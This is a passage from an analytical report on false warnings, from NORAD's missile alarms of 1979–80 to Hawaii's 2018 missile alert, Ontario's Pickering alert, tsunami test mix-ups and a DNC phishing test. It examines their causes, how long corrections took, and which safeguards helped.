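The last change was at SAC. Until June, its duty officer had to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors. According to Budura, SAC would wait until either NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the direct data supported it. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memorandum from an assistant defence secretary, describes a written clarification on 12 June and a conference call with the commands the next day, both meant to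 make sure that everyone understood the new procedures. The government declassified the memorandum in January 2025 but withheld the passage that sets out what the commands had to do.

Checking warnings against the sensors is the most general of these remedies, because it works against both a bad chip and a simulation in NORAD's computers. It would have been least effective against the March leaks, in which the false data came from the sensors' side.

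### How dangerous were the alarms?

Hart and Goldwater accepted that there would be more false alerts, but they denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. The machines had produced wrong information, they wrote, and "the human part correctly evaluated it". Sending crews to their aircraft was prudent and did not start an attack, which would have needed many more steps under senior civilian and military control.

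Their strongest evidence is how rarely an alarm rose through the levels of conference.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers evaluated 147 possible threats in eighteen months and went to the second level, a threat assessment conference, only four times. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Two of the four threat assessment conferences had physical causes: the falling rocket body of October 1979 and a Soviet training exercise in March 1980, in which submarines launched four missiles near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The alarms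 of 9 November and 3 June led to the other two conferences.

Brown made the same argument to Carter on 13 June. He said that automated equipment would sometimes produce misleading information, so the Pentagon had built "human safeguards" into the system, and that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data. The precautions taken in June were also far milder than the airborne alert that the country had maintained for years.

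More recently, the defence consultant Peter Huessy has used the senators' findings against campaigners who want to scrap land-based missiles. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, he argues that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, and that American forces can absorb a first strike and respond later, so no president has to act on a warning alone. His point about confirmation fits what happened in June. His account of what a president would do in a massive attack is untested and rests largely on unnamed former officials.

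Brown had been less calm a week earlier, when he called the situation "very serious" in the Department of Defense memorandum and said that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computer system. He also worried that repeated false alarms could lead officers to ignore a real one, and he told Carter that he was determined to prevent that. He wanted the Pentagon to be "brutally honest internally" and to make its repairs with as little publicity as possible.

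In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan treats the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, defence officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape because this was easier than admitting an organisational failure, and they persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

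Much of the record supports him. Somebody had chosen to check the lines with messages in the same format as attack warnings, and nobody at NORAD could see what it was sending. The command had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979 but had not received the money. NORAD staff told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980, which limited what the command could learn from these faults.

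The missing records also make the official totals hard to trust. Carter had read in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (Brzezinski, 1978) that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. Two or three equipment errors a year would have added up to several dozen over that period. The lower figure presumably left out errors that officers dismissed at once, though those errors could have revealed a weak circuit or a bad message format early.

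Marshall Shulman of the State Department had complained about this attitude a week after the November 1979 alarm. He wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that "a complacency about handling" them disturbed him. He also noticed that the procedures did not provide for telling the secretary of state about an all-out attack.

The White House's reaction in July 1980 fits his description. Stuart Eizenstat, a presidential adviser, proposed a study of the risk of accidental nuclear war. Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, advised against it. Some of his reasons were respectable, including that the Pentagon had already done a large study and briefed Congress. But he also warned that a new study could lead to debates about the weaknesses of command and communications, "debates we cannot win", which comes close to conceding the critics' point.

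Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, was more concerned with what a false alarm could lead to. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he argued that in the late 1970s American war plans came to include an option to launch while an attack was still under way. He thought this weakened an older safeguard, which was to wait for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. When a president has less time to decide, the decision depends more on how well good data is separated from bad in the first few minutes.

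Wright asks what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a real launch or a crisis. The Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year. If those tests were spread randomly and each flight lasted half an hour, the chance of one overlapping with a 33-minute alarm was less than 1 per cent. Officers could also usually dismiss a test quickly because the missile was heading somewhere harmless. A crisis is more worrying because it lasts days or weeks and makes an attack seem plausible. Perry, who had investigated the alarms as a Pentagon official and later became defence secretary, asked in his memoirs what would have happened if they had come during the Cuban missile crisis or a war in the Middle East.

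Hart and Goldwater were right about June 1980. The officers had good evidence against an attack, understood it quickly and never came close to involving the president. Brown's "no chance" is stronger than that evidence supports. The officers had working sensors that showed nothing, numbers that made little sense and no immediate reason to expect a war, yet they still raised the conference to the second level after NORAD had judged the data false. Their success is little evidence of how they would have handled a realistic false attack during a crisis.

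Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told a congressional subcommittee in September 1985 that NORAD had dealt with the faults of 1979 and 1980 but that "false events have not stopped". He also said, in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985), that the earlier alarms had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", a harsher verdict than the senators'. In his public testimony, he did not say how many false events had occurred since or how serious they were. Blair's account suggests that they were minor, since he found that failures continued after 1980 without setting off alert measures.

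Bowsher's more specific concern was that the command centres still processed data differently from NORAD, so they could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. Officers who compared two displays, as the new rules required, could therefore find a discrepancy that was not caused by a false alarm. The Pentagon had promised to replace the computers by 1987 but now expected the new ones in 1992 at the earliest.

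## Drills that became public alerts in Hawaii in 2018 and Ontario in 2020

NORAD's officers recognised that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false by comparing the computers' output with other evidence. In Hawaii on 13 January 2018, the mistake was human. The state's emergency agency was practising for a missile attack when one of its officers sent a real alert to phones, televisions and radios across the islands. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. Two years later, a routine test in Ontario produced a false alert about a nuclear power station, and the correction took almost three times as long.

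### A drill at shift change

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began its missile drills in 2017, amid tension between the United States and North Korea. In a real attack, US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters, would telephone the agency's warning officers, who would then work through a 20-step checklist. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's internal inquiry, reports that the officers had practised the checklist 26 times.

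During drills, officers only pretended to carry out most of the steps, such as sounding the sirens and closing the steel doors of the operations centre. The checklist marked the public alert step "actual", however, because an officer did log in to the alert software and send a test message. The message was supposed to stop at FEMA's gateway, which passes alerts from local authorities to broadcasters and phone companies. Every drill therefore put an officer at the live terminal, where one wrong menu choice could alert the whole state.

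*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation to the FCC by one of its attorneys, is the fullest early account of that morning. The midnight shift had already run the drill once without trouble. Its supervisor decided to run it again, unannounced, when the day shift took over at 8:00, because a shift change is a difficult time to respond to an attack. The supervisor mentioned this to the incoming day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the officers going home, so nobody was supervising the day shift when the drill began.

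At 8:05 the midnight supervisor called the watch centre, posing as Pacific Command, and played a recording to the three officers on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle used wording meant for a real public alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill".

Wiley treats the recording as a departure from the agency's drill script. Oliveira's account suggests that the checklist manual was partly to blame, because the supervisor had recorded the notification script from it. Oliveira recommended removing "real world" and "this is not a drill" from the version used for practice.

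The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he heard "this is not a drill" but did not hear "exercise". At 8:07 he selected the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test templates together. He then clicked yes on a prompt to confirm that he wanted to send "this Alert". The same wording appeared for tests. The other officers had understood that it was a drill, and they learned that a real alert had gone out when his phone sounded the warning tone a minute later.

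After the click, the alert distribution system worked as designed. Most broadcasters and all four national phone carriers in Hawaii relayed the alert within seconds, and none of them had the discretion to question it, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony by a senior FCC official. FEMA could not have caught the mistake either, because its staff have no way of knowing whether a local alert is wrong, according to *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (DHS OIG, 2018), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

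According to DHS OIG, the message on phones warned that a ballistic missile was heading for Hawaii, told people to take shelter at once and ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The version for radio and television added that Pacific Command had detected the threat, although it had detected nothing. That sentence came from a template written for a real attack.

### Wrong button or sincere belief?

On the day of the alert, Governor David Ige said that an employee had "pushed the wrong button", according to Fortune's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018). Officials later said the employee had chosen the wrong option from a menu. They never disclosed that the employee believed the attack was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *HI-EMA worker believed state was under attack, FCC says*. The public learned this from the FCC on 30 January.

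The FCC could not yet test the officer's account, because he had refused to speak to its investigators and they had only what the agency passed on from his written statement. Wiley said the FCC could not fully judge whether he had sent the alert on purpose or by accident, but noted that he had correctly remembered the phrase "this is not a drill". His memory of the phrase shows that he heard that part of the recording, but not that he believed it. An officer who had simply clicked the wrong line would also have had a reason to say he believed it.

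Oliveira found some support for the officer's account. Colleagues said he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. When a supervisor told him to cancel the alert, he sat without responding until another officer took control of his mouse. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations* recounts an early February interview in which he said he had been "100 percent sure" the attack was real. In its final report in April, the FCC accepted that he had believed this. He probably did, though the evidence for his state of mind comes mainly from him.

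Investigators also disagreed about his training. The agency had introduced new alert software only in mid-December 2017. Oliveira reported that many officers found the training inadequate, but DHS OIG concluded that the vendor had trained them adequately. The dispute matters little if the officer meant to send a live alert, because he operated the software correctly.

Effective prevention depends on which of the two explanations is correct. Oliveira recommended a prompt asking whether the user wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". This would probably stop someone who had clicked the wrong line, but someone who believed that a missile was on its way would confirm the alert.

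Requiring a second authorisation would deal with both possibilities. McGinnis pointed out that the officer was the only person who thought the attack was real, so requiring another officer's approval would have prevented the alert. The agency had no such rule, so one person could warn the entire state without consulting a colleague or supervisor.

### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency knew almost immediately that the alert was false. Most of the times below come from Wiley, and some differ by a minute from those in Oliveira's log.

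| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false; an officer tells the counties over a dedicated line |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no missile |
| 8:24 | The governor repeats the post, having been unable to do so earlier because he did not know his Twitter password |
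| 8:26 | A first call to FEMA goes unanswered |
| 8:27 | Staff discuss how to send a correction |
| 8:30 | Staff reach FEMA and agree within 45 seconds on which alert code to use |
| 8:31 | A deputy chief logs in and starts preparing the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, televisions and radios |

The cancellation at 8:12 instructed equipment to stop passing the alert on, so phones that had been switched off would not receive it later. It did not remove the message from phones that already had it or notify anyone that the message was false.

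Staff then spent 15 minutes telephoning county officials and broadcasters, while worried callers jammed the agency's lines, before they met to discuss a correction. Another 14 minutes passed between the deputy chief's login and the release of the correction. Together these two periods account for 29 of the 38 minutes. A ready-made correction, with an instruction to send it at once, would have prevented most of both delays.

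The consultation with FEMA accounted for much less of the delay, although investigators gave it a lot of attention. Oliveira found that the agency wrongly believed it had to consult FEMA. Agency staff later told DHS OIG that they had known they did not need permission but wanted advice because the first alert had been so serious. Oliveira's finding is more convincing because a deputy chief at the agency originally wrote that he sent the correction "after getting authorization" from FEMA, and FEMA asked him to say instead that he had requested advice.

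The drills ended after the seventh step on the checklist, so the officers practised sending an alert but never ending one. The last steps covered what to do if Pacific Command decided that a real missile would miss, or if the expected time of impact passed without news, but no step covered a false alert.

The agency's planners had already identified the need for an "all clear" message, and Oliveira concluded that the long delay would not have happened if the agency had developed one in the previous two months. The written review of three formal exercises in December did not mention the problem. According to Honolulu Civil Beat (2018), a second state inquiry found that the agency had broken its own protocols by starting the drills without a plan to cancel an alert or declare the danger over.

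### Sirens that seemed to confirm the alert

A naval duty officer at Pearl Harbor saw the alert on his phone and set off the base's warning sirens. His instructions required him to get confirmation from a more senior duty officer for any warning that came from outside the military chain of command, but he did not ask for it. Rear Admiral Patrick Piercey of Pacific Command described the episode at an April 2018 Senate hearing, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025).

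People near the base could now hear military sirens as well as read the phone message. Colleen Hanabusa, who represented Hawaii in Congress, told the hearing that workers fled the base and that a television banner read "PACOM confirms", using the command's abbreviation. The sirens added no evidence, because they had the same source as the phone message. The matching displays in American command posts in November 1979 had been misleading for the same reason.

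Independent evidence was available, because Pacific Command already knew there had been no launch when the state agency told it so at 8:10. If the checklist had required warning officers to call back on a known number before sending an alert, they would have discovered the drill. In a real attack, though, the call would have used up some of the few minutes people had to take shelter.

Piercey said the naval officer had made the wrong decision, but he did not want to discourage initiative in an emergency. Senator Brian Schatz, who chaired the hearing, sympathised. He was more troubled by the state agency's staff, who he thought had been so worried about breaking federal procedures that they failed to tell people they were safe.

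### What people did during the alert

Federal officials wrote of "widespread panic". Researchers who asked people about their experience found a different picture.

DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed island residents for *Death was not in the agenda for the day*. Most did not seek shelter immediately, according to *Don't panic*, the University of Georgia's account of the results. They first looked for more information by checking news outlets and social media and watching what others were doing, which disaster researchers call "milling". Sixteen per cent said they saw and shared a tweet in which Representative Tulsi Gabbard said the warning was an error. The survey recruited volunteers through social media and email, so it probably overrepresented people who look for news online.

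A researcher from the University of Delaware, who arrived two days after the alert to interview people, also found that some had believed the attack was real and others had not. Many had been frightened, but the most common reaction was confusion, and almost nobody used the word "panic". Neither project can reliably show what share of Hawaii's population believed the alert.

Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, collected 14,530 original tweets by keyword and compared those from the 38 minutes before the correction with those from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Afterwards, many blamed the authorities, said they had not known how to take shelter or asked how they could trust the next warning. The researchers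 identified themes but did not estimate how common each one was among the public.

The second group measured how long the fear lasted. It analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, most of them probably residents, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. Anxiety in the tweets rose by 3.4 per cent every 15 minutes until the correction, according to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*, and stayed high for at least two days in some people. If the increases compounded, the total rise over the 38 minutes was about 9 per cent. This measures the language people used in public, so it may miss those too frightened or busy to post.

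People expected a missile to land within about 12 to 15 minutes, according to a paper from the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre. The agency first posted on social media after 13 minutes. Anyone who relied on the phone alert learned that the warning was false more than 20 minutes after the expected impact.

The alert also affected trust. DeYoung's respondents said they would be more likely to believe a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. She noted that earlier disaster research has generally found that false alarms do not cause people to ignore later warnings. It is hard to know how far that finding applies to missile warnings, which most people had never received before.

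### The Pickering alert

On the morning of 12 January 2020, people across Ontario received an emergency alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station, just east of Toronto, although no incident had occurred. The alert said that there had been no abnormal release of radioactivity and that people nearby did not need to take protective action.

The provincial government's investigation, published that February, found that a duty officer at the province's emergency operations centre had been testing the alert system around a shift change. He thought he was logged in to the training system, but he was in the live one. The plant's operator said publicly within the hour that the alert was an error, but the province took 108 minutes to send a second alert saying so. Provincial staff had been unsure how to correct the first.

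The Ontario officer knew he was running a test but was mistaken about which system he was using. In Hawaii, the officer sent the alert he meant to send, wrongly believing that there was an attack. The same safeguards would therefore have worked differently in the two cases.

| Safeguard | Hawaii, 2018 | Ontario, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second officer | Would have stopped the alert, since the other officers knew it was a drill | Would have helped only if the second officer checked which system was open |
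| Clearly different test and live screens | Little help if the officer meant to send a live alert | Would probably have stopped the alert |
| Prepared correction and authority to send it | Could have saved most of the 38 minutes | Could have saved most of the 108 minutes |

A second officer in Ontario could easily have approved the message as a test, because both officers would have expected test messages at that time of day. The second officer would need to check where the message was going as well as what it said.

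### What changed

Hawaii added a cancellation function on the day of the alert and an "all clear" option 11 days later. It also required two credentialed officers to approve every alert and test. Including tests was sensible because someone can send a live message thinking it is a test. DHS OIG found that Monterey Park, California, had made that mistake with software that had no way to cancel the message.

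The agency also asked its vendor to separate the test and live parts of the software more clearly. Wiley said this was already common practice elsewhere. Other products had a separate login or application for live alerts, or marked test screens with colours and watermarks.

The FCC's final report in April 2018 recommended similar measures to every alerting authority. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards* (2018) lists them, among them tests in a closed environment, approval by more than one person for any alert that affects much of the population, and corrections through the same systems that carried the false alert. The FCC also advised against using the phrase "This is Not a Drill" in test messages. Leaving it out would have removed the contradiction from the Hawaii recording.

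Authorities could ignore these recommendations. In 2018, more than 1,000 state, local and other bodies could send alerts through FEMA's gateway, using software from 23 approved vendors. FEMA had asked the vendors in 2015 to let users preview and cancel messages, but it did not require this, and some never added the functions. After DHS OIG recommended making them compulsory, FEMA committed to writing them into its agreements with alerting authorities by the end of October 2019. This would place the requirement on the authorities that bought the software, although DHS OIG had wanted FEMA to impose it on the vendors.

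Nobody knew how often such mistakes happened. FEMA did not officially track them, although it thought they were infrequent. Jessica Rosenworcel, an FCC commissioner, said at the Senate hearing that the FCC had no reporting system for false alerts either, and that she had learned of recent ones in Iowa and California from the news.

Hawaii's missile procedure did not last long enough to show whether the new safeguards worked. The state had shelved its missile warning programme by December 2019, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 40 (2018)* (2019). Its emergency agency no longer had a specific protocol for a missile alert and would have used its general one for rare emergencies. Later that month, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2020 made missile alerts on FEMA's system a federal responsibility, as Schatz and others had wanted. This brings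 the decision closer to the people who can see the sensor data, but federal officers also run drills, so a second authorisation and a prepared correction are still needed.

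## Test messages and old records that receivers published as real warnings

Hawaii's broadcasters and phone companies relayed the false missile alert automatically. In three other American false alarms, in 1971, 2017 and 2018, receivers had to interpret each message using its wording, codes, date and proof of origin. Some published warnings that others held back.

### A valid code word on a false alert

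In 1971 the president could take over US radio and television through the Emergency Broadcast System, the predecessor of the Emergency Alert System. Stations received the order to activate it on the teletype printers of two news agencies, the Associated Press and United Press International. To prevent hoaxes and mistakes, each order carried a code word that changed daily. Stations did not have to act on an order without the correct code word, according to the encyclopaedia article *Emergency Broadcast System*.

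At 9:33 a.m. Eastern time on 20 February, an operator at the National Warning Center, inside Cheyenne Mountain, was due to send the weekly test. He had one tape for the test and two for real emergencies, and he ran one of the emergency tapes by mistake. Its message ordered stations, in the president's name, to stop normal broadcasting immediately, and included the code word "hatefulness".

An eyewitness account from the Goethe-Institut describes what happened at Channel 44, a Chicago television station. Staff opened a sealed red envelope that listed two code words for each day, one to start an alert and one to end it. The starting word for 20 February was indeed "hatefulness". They then had to find the prepared announcement, broadcast it and take the station off the air.

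Checking a code word authenticates a message by giving evidence of who sent it. Here the evidence correctly indicated that the order had come from the warning centre. But the word was on the tape whether or not anyone had decided to use it, so it could not show that the president had ordered anything or that there was an emergency. The check could have stopped a forged message from an outsider, but it did not protect against a mistake by an authorised sender.

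The code words then delayed the correction. As in Hawaii, the staff were not prepared to cancel an alert. They could not find the word for ending one, and six attempts to cancel the order failed, according to the journalist Erin Blakemore. More than 40 minutes after the first transmission, they sent a cancellation with the right word, "impish". Until then, a station that relied on code words had to treat the false order as real and reject the attempts to correct it.

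Many stations stayed on the air anyway. The Connecticut station WTIC verified that the alert was an error and did not switch to emergency programming, according to the WTIC Alumni Site. The order arrived when stations were expecting the weekly test, which probably helped others guess the truth and was a better reason for doubt than anything in the message itself.

The same doubt would have been dangerous in a real emergency, because an attack could have come at the usual time for a test. One station worker complained to United Press International, "They could've been dropping H-bombs on us." The stations that ignored the order avoided a false alarm, but their inaction showed that the system might fail to deliver a real warning.

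According to the historian Steve Hoffbeck (2020), investigators told the centre to keep the emergency tape in a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter instead of beside the test tape. The change made a slip less likely and would have delayed a real warning by only seconds. It didn't help stations detect a mistake, however, because an emergency tape sent in error would still carry a valid code word. Almost 47 years later, Hawaii's emergency agency had its test and live alerts side by side in a software menu.

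### The 1925 earthquake that arrived in 2017

In 1971, staff at the stations could check the teletype before anything went on air. By 2017 the Los Angeles Times had automated this step for earthquakes. The paper's program, Quakebot, puts data from USGS reports of earthquakes above a certain size into a pre-written template, LAist explains. On 21 June 2017 it produced a story about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake at Isla Vista, near Santa Barbara, that had actually happened in 1925.

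A seismologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told USGS that its database gave the wrong location for the 1925 earthquake, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017). Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) corrected the record, but during the update the year changed from 1925 to 2025. At 4:49 p.m. Pacific time, USGS's Earthquake Notification Service emailed the old record to its subscribers as a new earthquake. Quakebot wrote its story from the email, and the newspaper's account automatically tweeted the story.

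Accounts differ on how the year changed. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the notification software misinterpreted the date and changed it to 2025. A Caltech spokeswoman said that a seismologist had set the date to 2025 while revising the record, according to GantNews, and a USGS spokesman blamed both "human error and software". USGS's erratum is more specific and comes from the organisation that ran the software, but Caltech had little reason to blame its own employee unless it believed this was true.

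Route Fifty compared the error to the Y2K bug, in which software that stores years as two digits confuses one century with another. This might explain how 25 became 2025.

The year served as the record's test label because it showed that the earthquake was historical. The magnitude came from a real, destructive earthquake, so a program checking for implausible measurements would not have flagged it.

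The alert described an earthquake on 29 June 2025, eight years in the future. The date kept most news organisations from reacting directly to the alert, according to BBC News' *California earthquake alarm sounded*. USGS or the newspaper could have stopped it with a rule that rejects future dates, whether a person or a program had introduced the error. Quakebot evidently had no such rule. But the rule would have failed if the software had stamped the old record with the current date and time.

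There was other evidence against the alert. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017) points out that USGS's automated emails carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them, and that the earthquake never appeared on the USGS website. An earthquake of that size would also have shaken much of southern California, so staff at the newspaper that published the alert would probably have felt it. A reporter could have checked all this in a minute or two, but the newspaper had skipped that step to publish faster.

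USGS tweeted a correction after 14 minutes, according to GantNews. It posted a fuller statement on its website within half an hour, but subscribers who had received the false alert by email waited about an hour for a correcting email, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017). TheWrap's *Fake California Earthquake Alert Sends Twitter Into a Tizzy* (2017) reports that the Los Angeles Times deleted its tweet and explained that Quakebot had relied on an incorrect USGS alert.

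### A tsunami test that looked real to software

Both people and programs could detect the wrong year in the 2017 alert. On 6 February 2018, people could easily tell that a message was a test, but some programs treated it as a real warning.

At about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, the National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska, part of the National Weather Service, sent a routine monthly test. The app of AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, then sent a notification to people along the East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. The notification announced a tsunami warning in effect until 9:28 a.m. and named the weather service as its source, according to WHDH's *National Weather Service says no tsunami warning for New England despite alert* (2018). Only users who opened the notification saw that it was a test.

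The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tsunami alert startles Jersey Shore, East and Gulf Coasts* (2018) reports that, after a false tsunami warning, one New Jersey resident wondered whether she could drive west fast enough. She then realised that no sirens were sounding, checked her weather app and found the weather service's denial. Weather service offices had begun posting denials within five minutes, according to The Hill's *National Weather Service investigating false tsunami warning* (2018).

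NPR (2018) reported that the weather service said neither it nor the tsunami centre was responsible for the notification. AccuWeather (2018) replied around midday that the header contained the word "TEST", but that the computer-readable codes indicated a real warning. It said its software had scanned the whole message and read those codes correctly. The weather service investigated and said it had coded the message as a test, according to iNFOnews' *The Latest*.

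That evening AccuWeather changed its argument. It now said that the coding was "conflicted", with one element indicating a real warning and another a possible test. It said its system had treated the message as a real warning because that would save lives if the tsunami were real.

### How one message can have two meanings

Weather service alerts contain a Valid Time Event Code, a line that programs can process without interpreting the surrounding prose. The table compares two of these codes. One is from the National Tsunami Warning Center's (2018) cancellation of a real warning after an earthquake off Alaska that January. The other is from a more recent test, the center's *TEST...Tsunami Message Number 1...TEST* (2026).

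| Part of the code | Real warning, January 2018 | Test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | O (operational) | T (test) |
| Action | CAN (cancelled) | NEW |
| Issuing office | PAAQ | PAAQ |
| Hazard | TS (tsunami) | TS |
| Level | W (warning) | W |
| Event number | 0003 | 9011 |

A test message has the same code as a new tsunami warning except for the status letter and the number. A program that checks only the hazard and level will treat the test as a real warning. If it then writes a short notification from those fields, its users won't see the message's prose, which repeatedly includes the word "test". The on-screen text in the 2011 national alert test misled viewers in the same way.

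The February test probably had the right status letter. Newsday (2018) cites a Washington Post review that found a T at the start of the code in every alert the weather service sent, as in earlier tests. AccuWeather's second statement conceded that part of the coding indicated a test. The company had described this label in a 2014 letter, in which its chief executive, Barry Myers, complained that relying on the word in the header and the status in the code was "a less than perfect system".

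In a thread that Randy Jennings began on a storm-watchers' forum, *Confusing 'tsunami warning' alert sent to major cities*, another contributor offered an explanation for why the coding looked "conflicted". The contributor wrote that the weather service's software sometimes reused event numbers and had given the test the same number as January's real warning. AccuWeather tracked events by number, so its system treated the test as part of that warning.

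The tsunami centre's file confirms that January's warning was number 0003. The claims about the test's number and how AccuWeather's software used it come from the forum post. The explanation is plausible because it fits both companies' evidence. A message with a correct T and a real warning's number would have been properly labelled but still confusing.

AccuWeather also had a point about the wider problem, because more than one company's software had failed to recognise the test. Users of The Weather Channel's app and website saw the false warning too. But both sides had reasons to defend themselves. The weather service had sent the message, and Myers was President Trump's nominee to lead the agency that oversees the weather service.

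AccuWeather's choice to publish when labels conflict is harder to judge. The weather service tests the system every month and very rarely has to warn the East Coast of a tsunami, so a message with conflicting labels is much more likely to be a test. But a missed tsunami could kill many people, which can justify publishing a warning even when it is probably false. The company could have distinguished tests from real warnings more reliably by checking for an earthquake. January's real message gave an earthquake's magnitude, location and time, whereas the July 2026 test mentions no earthquake. Some tsunamis have other causes, so AccuWeather could not safely reject every warning that failed this check, but it could have made a quick call to the tsunami centre.

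### A label lost in transmission

In May 2018, radio and television stations in Alaska broadcast another tsunami test as a real warning. Daryl Herzmann, a systems analyst at Iowa State University, explained the error in AccuWeather's *Miscoded test Tsunami Warning wrongly distributed in Alaska and causes public concern* (2018). The test went out twice. The first copy broke off about halfway through and lacked the part of the code that marks a message as a test. The second copy was complete, and software correctly identified it as a test.

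People had little more information than the software did. The broadcast version did not mention a test until the end, according to CBS Los Angeles' *'There Is NO Tsunami Warning'* (2018).

The weather service said that it had coded the test properly, but that someone had retransmitted it in a shortened form, which removed the label. It blamed an outside vendor for decoding the message wrongly. In *False tsunami alarm*, Czarnecki (2018) forwarded a post by Rob Dale to a mailing list for alert engineers. Dale blamed the weather service instead, saying that it had cut off the message before sending it to everyone, and that it regularly did this. He did not know why equipment had acted on this message and not the others.

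The weather service and the vendor could both be at fault. If the weather service cut the message short, the vendor's software still had to handle an incomplete code. Treating the code as a real warning risks a false alarm, but discarding it risks missing a real tsunami warning that arrived damaged. The software could have requested a new copy, and in this case a complete one existed.

In October 2018 the National Weather Service announced a new format for tsunami messages, which took effect the following April (*Service Change Notice 18-94*, 2018). The new format moved the code near the top of the message, where a shortened copy is more likely to include it, and reserved event numbers beginning with 9 for tests, so that a test could no longer share a number with a real warning. These changes fit the forum's explanation of the February alert, though the notice does not mention AccuWeather.

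The weather service said the changes were meant to "eliminate the possibility" of tests going out as real warnings. "Eliminate" was too strong, because software that ignores both the status letter and the event number can still treat a test as a real warning. Harold Brown had also used the word about NORAD's new rules in 1979, and it was too strong then too.

The July 2026 test is labeled for programs with the T and a number in the 9000 range, and for people with repeated notices in English and Spanish. It also includes instructions to weather offices not to activate emergency alert systems and a request that websites and apps not distribute it, but both are in prose, which an automated program may never process.

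The weather service could avoid much of the risk by removing the warning codes from its tests. NORAD did something similar with its line checks after June 1980, but it only needed to know whether the lines worked. The weather service also uses its tests to find faults among the hundreds of vendors that redistribute its messages, and a message without warning codes would not test whether their software can recognise a warning.

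## When one organisation's test sets off another's detector

The tsunami centre can label its tests because it writes the messages that receivers act on. In two other cases, the organisation whose detector raised the alarm had no part in the activity detected, and nothing the detector received was labelled as a test. In August 2018, a security company found a copy of a login page used by the Democratic Party. In March 2025, equipment on airliners near Washington picked up radio replies that seemed to come from another aircraft. Both detectors accurately reported what they received, but only people in other organisations could have explained it.

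### A fake login page

Democratic campaigns use a platform called VoteBuilder, owned by the private company NGP VAN, to track potential voters and plan canvassing. In the summer of 2018, the Democratic Party had reason to worry about security because hackers had broken into its network about two years earlier and the midterm elections were less than three months away.

The security firm Lookout ran software that searched for phishing sites, which imitate real login pages to collect people's passwords. Lookout (2018) explained that it aimed to find these sites before an attacker could send anyone a link. The software flagged a copy of an NGP VAN login page on a server belonging to the hosting company DigitalOcean. A Lookout engineer began investigating, and the firm then alerted DigitalOcean, NGP VAN and the Democratic National Committee (DNC).

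The DNC received the warning on Tuesday 21 August, according to Bloomberg's *DNC Backtracks on Cyberattack Claim, Says It Was Only a ‘Test’*. It told the FBI the same day, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *DNC*, which relays the Washington Post's reporting. The page came down within hours, before it captured any passwords, SecurityWeek reported. On Wednesday the incident was publicly reported as an attempted attack. The DNC's security chief, Bob Lord, then announced that the page was part of a simulated phishing test. Gizmodo dates his reversal to late Wednesday evening and the Free Beacon to Thursday morning, so the party took between one and two days to learn that the page was a test.

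The Michigan Democratic Party's chairman said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the party had approved the test. The party wanted to find out whether campaign staff would hand over their passwords. Lord said that neither the DNC nor its vendors had authorised the test. Accounts of who built the page differ slightly. Barrow's *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (2018) describes a technology company hired by the Michigan party, while KUNC's *DNC Says Attempted Cyberattack Wasn't Russia. It Was A Test From Michigan* (2018) refers to friendly volunteers.

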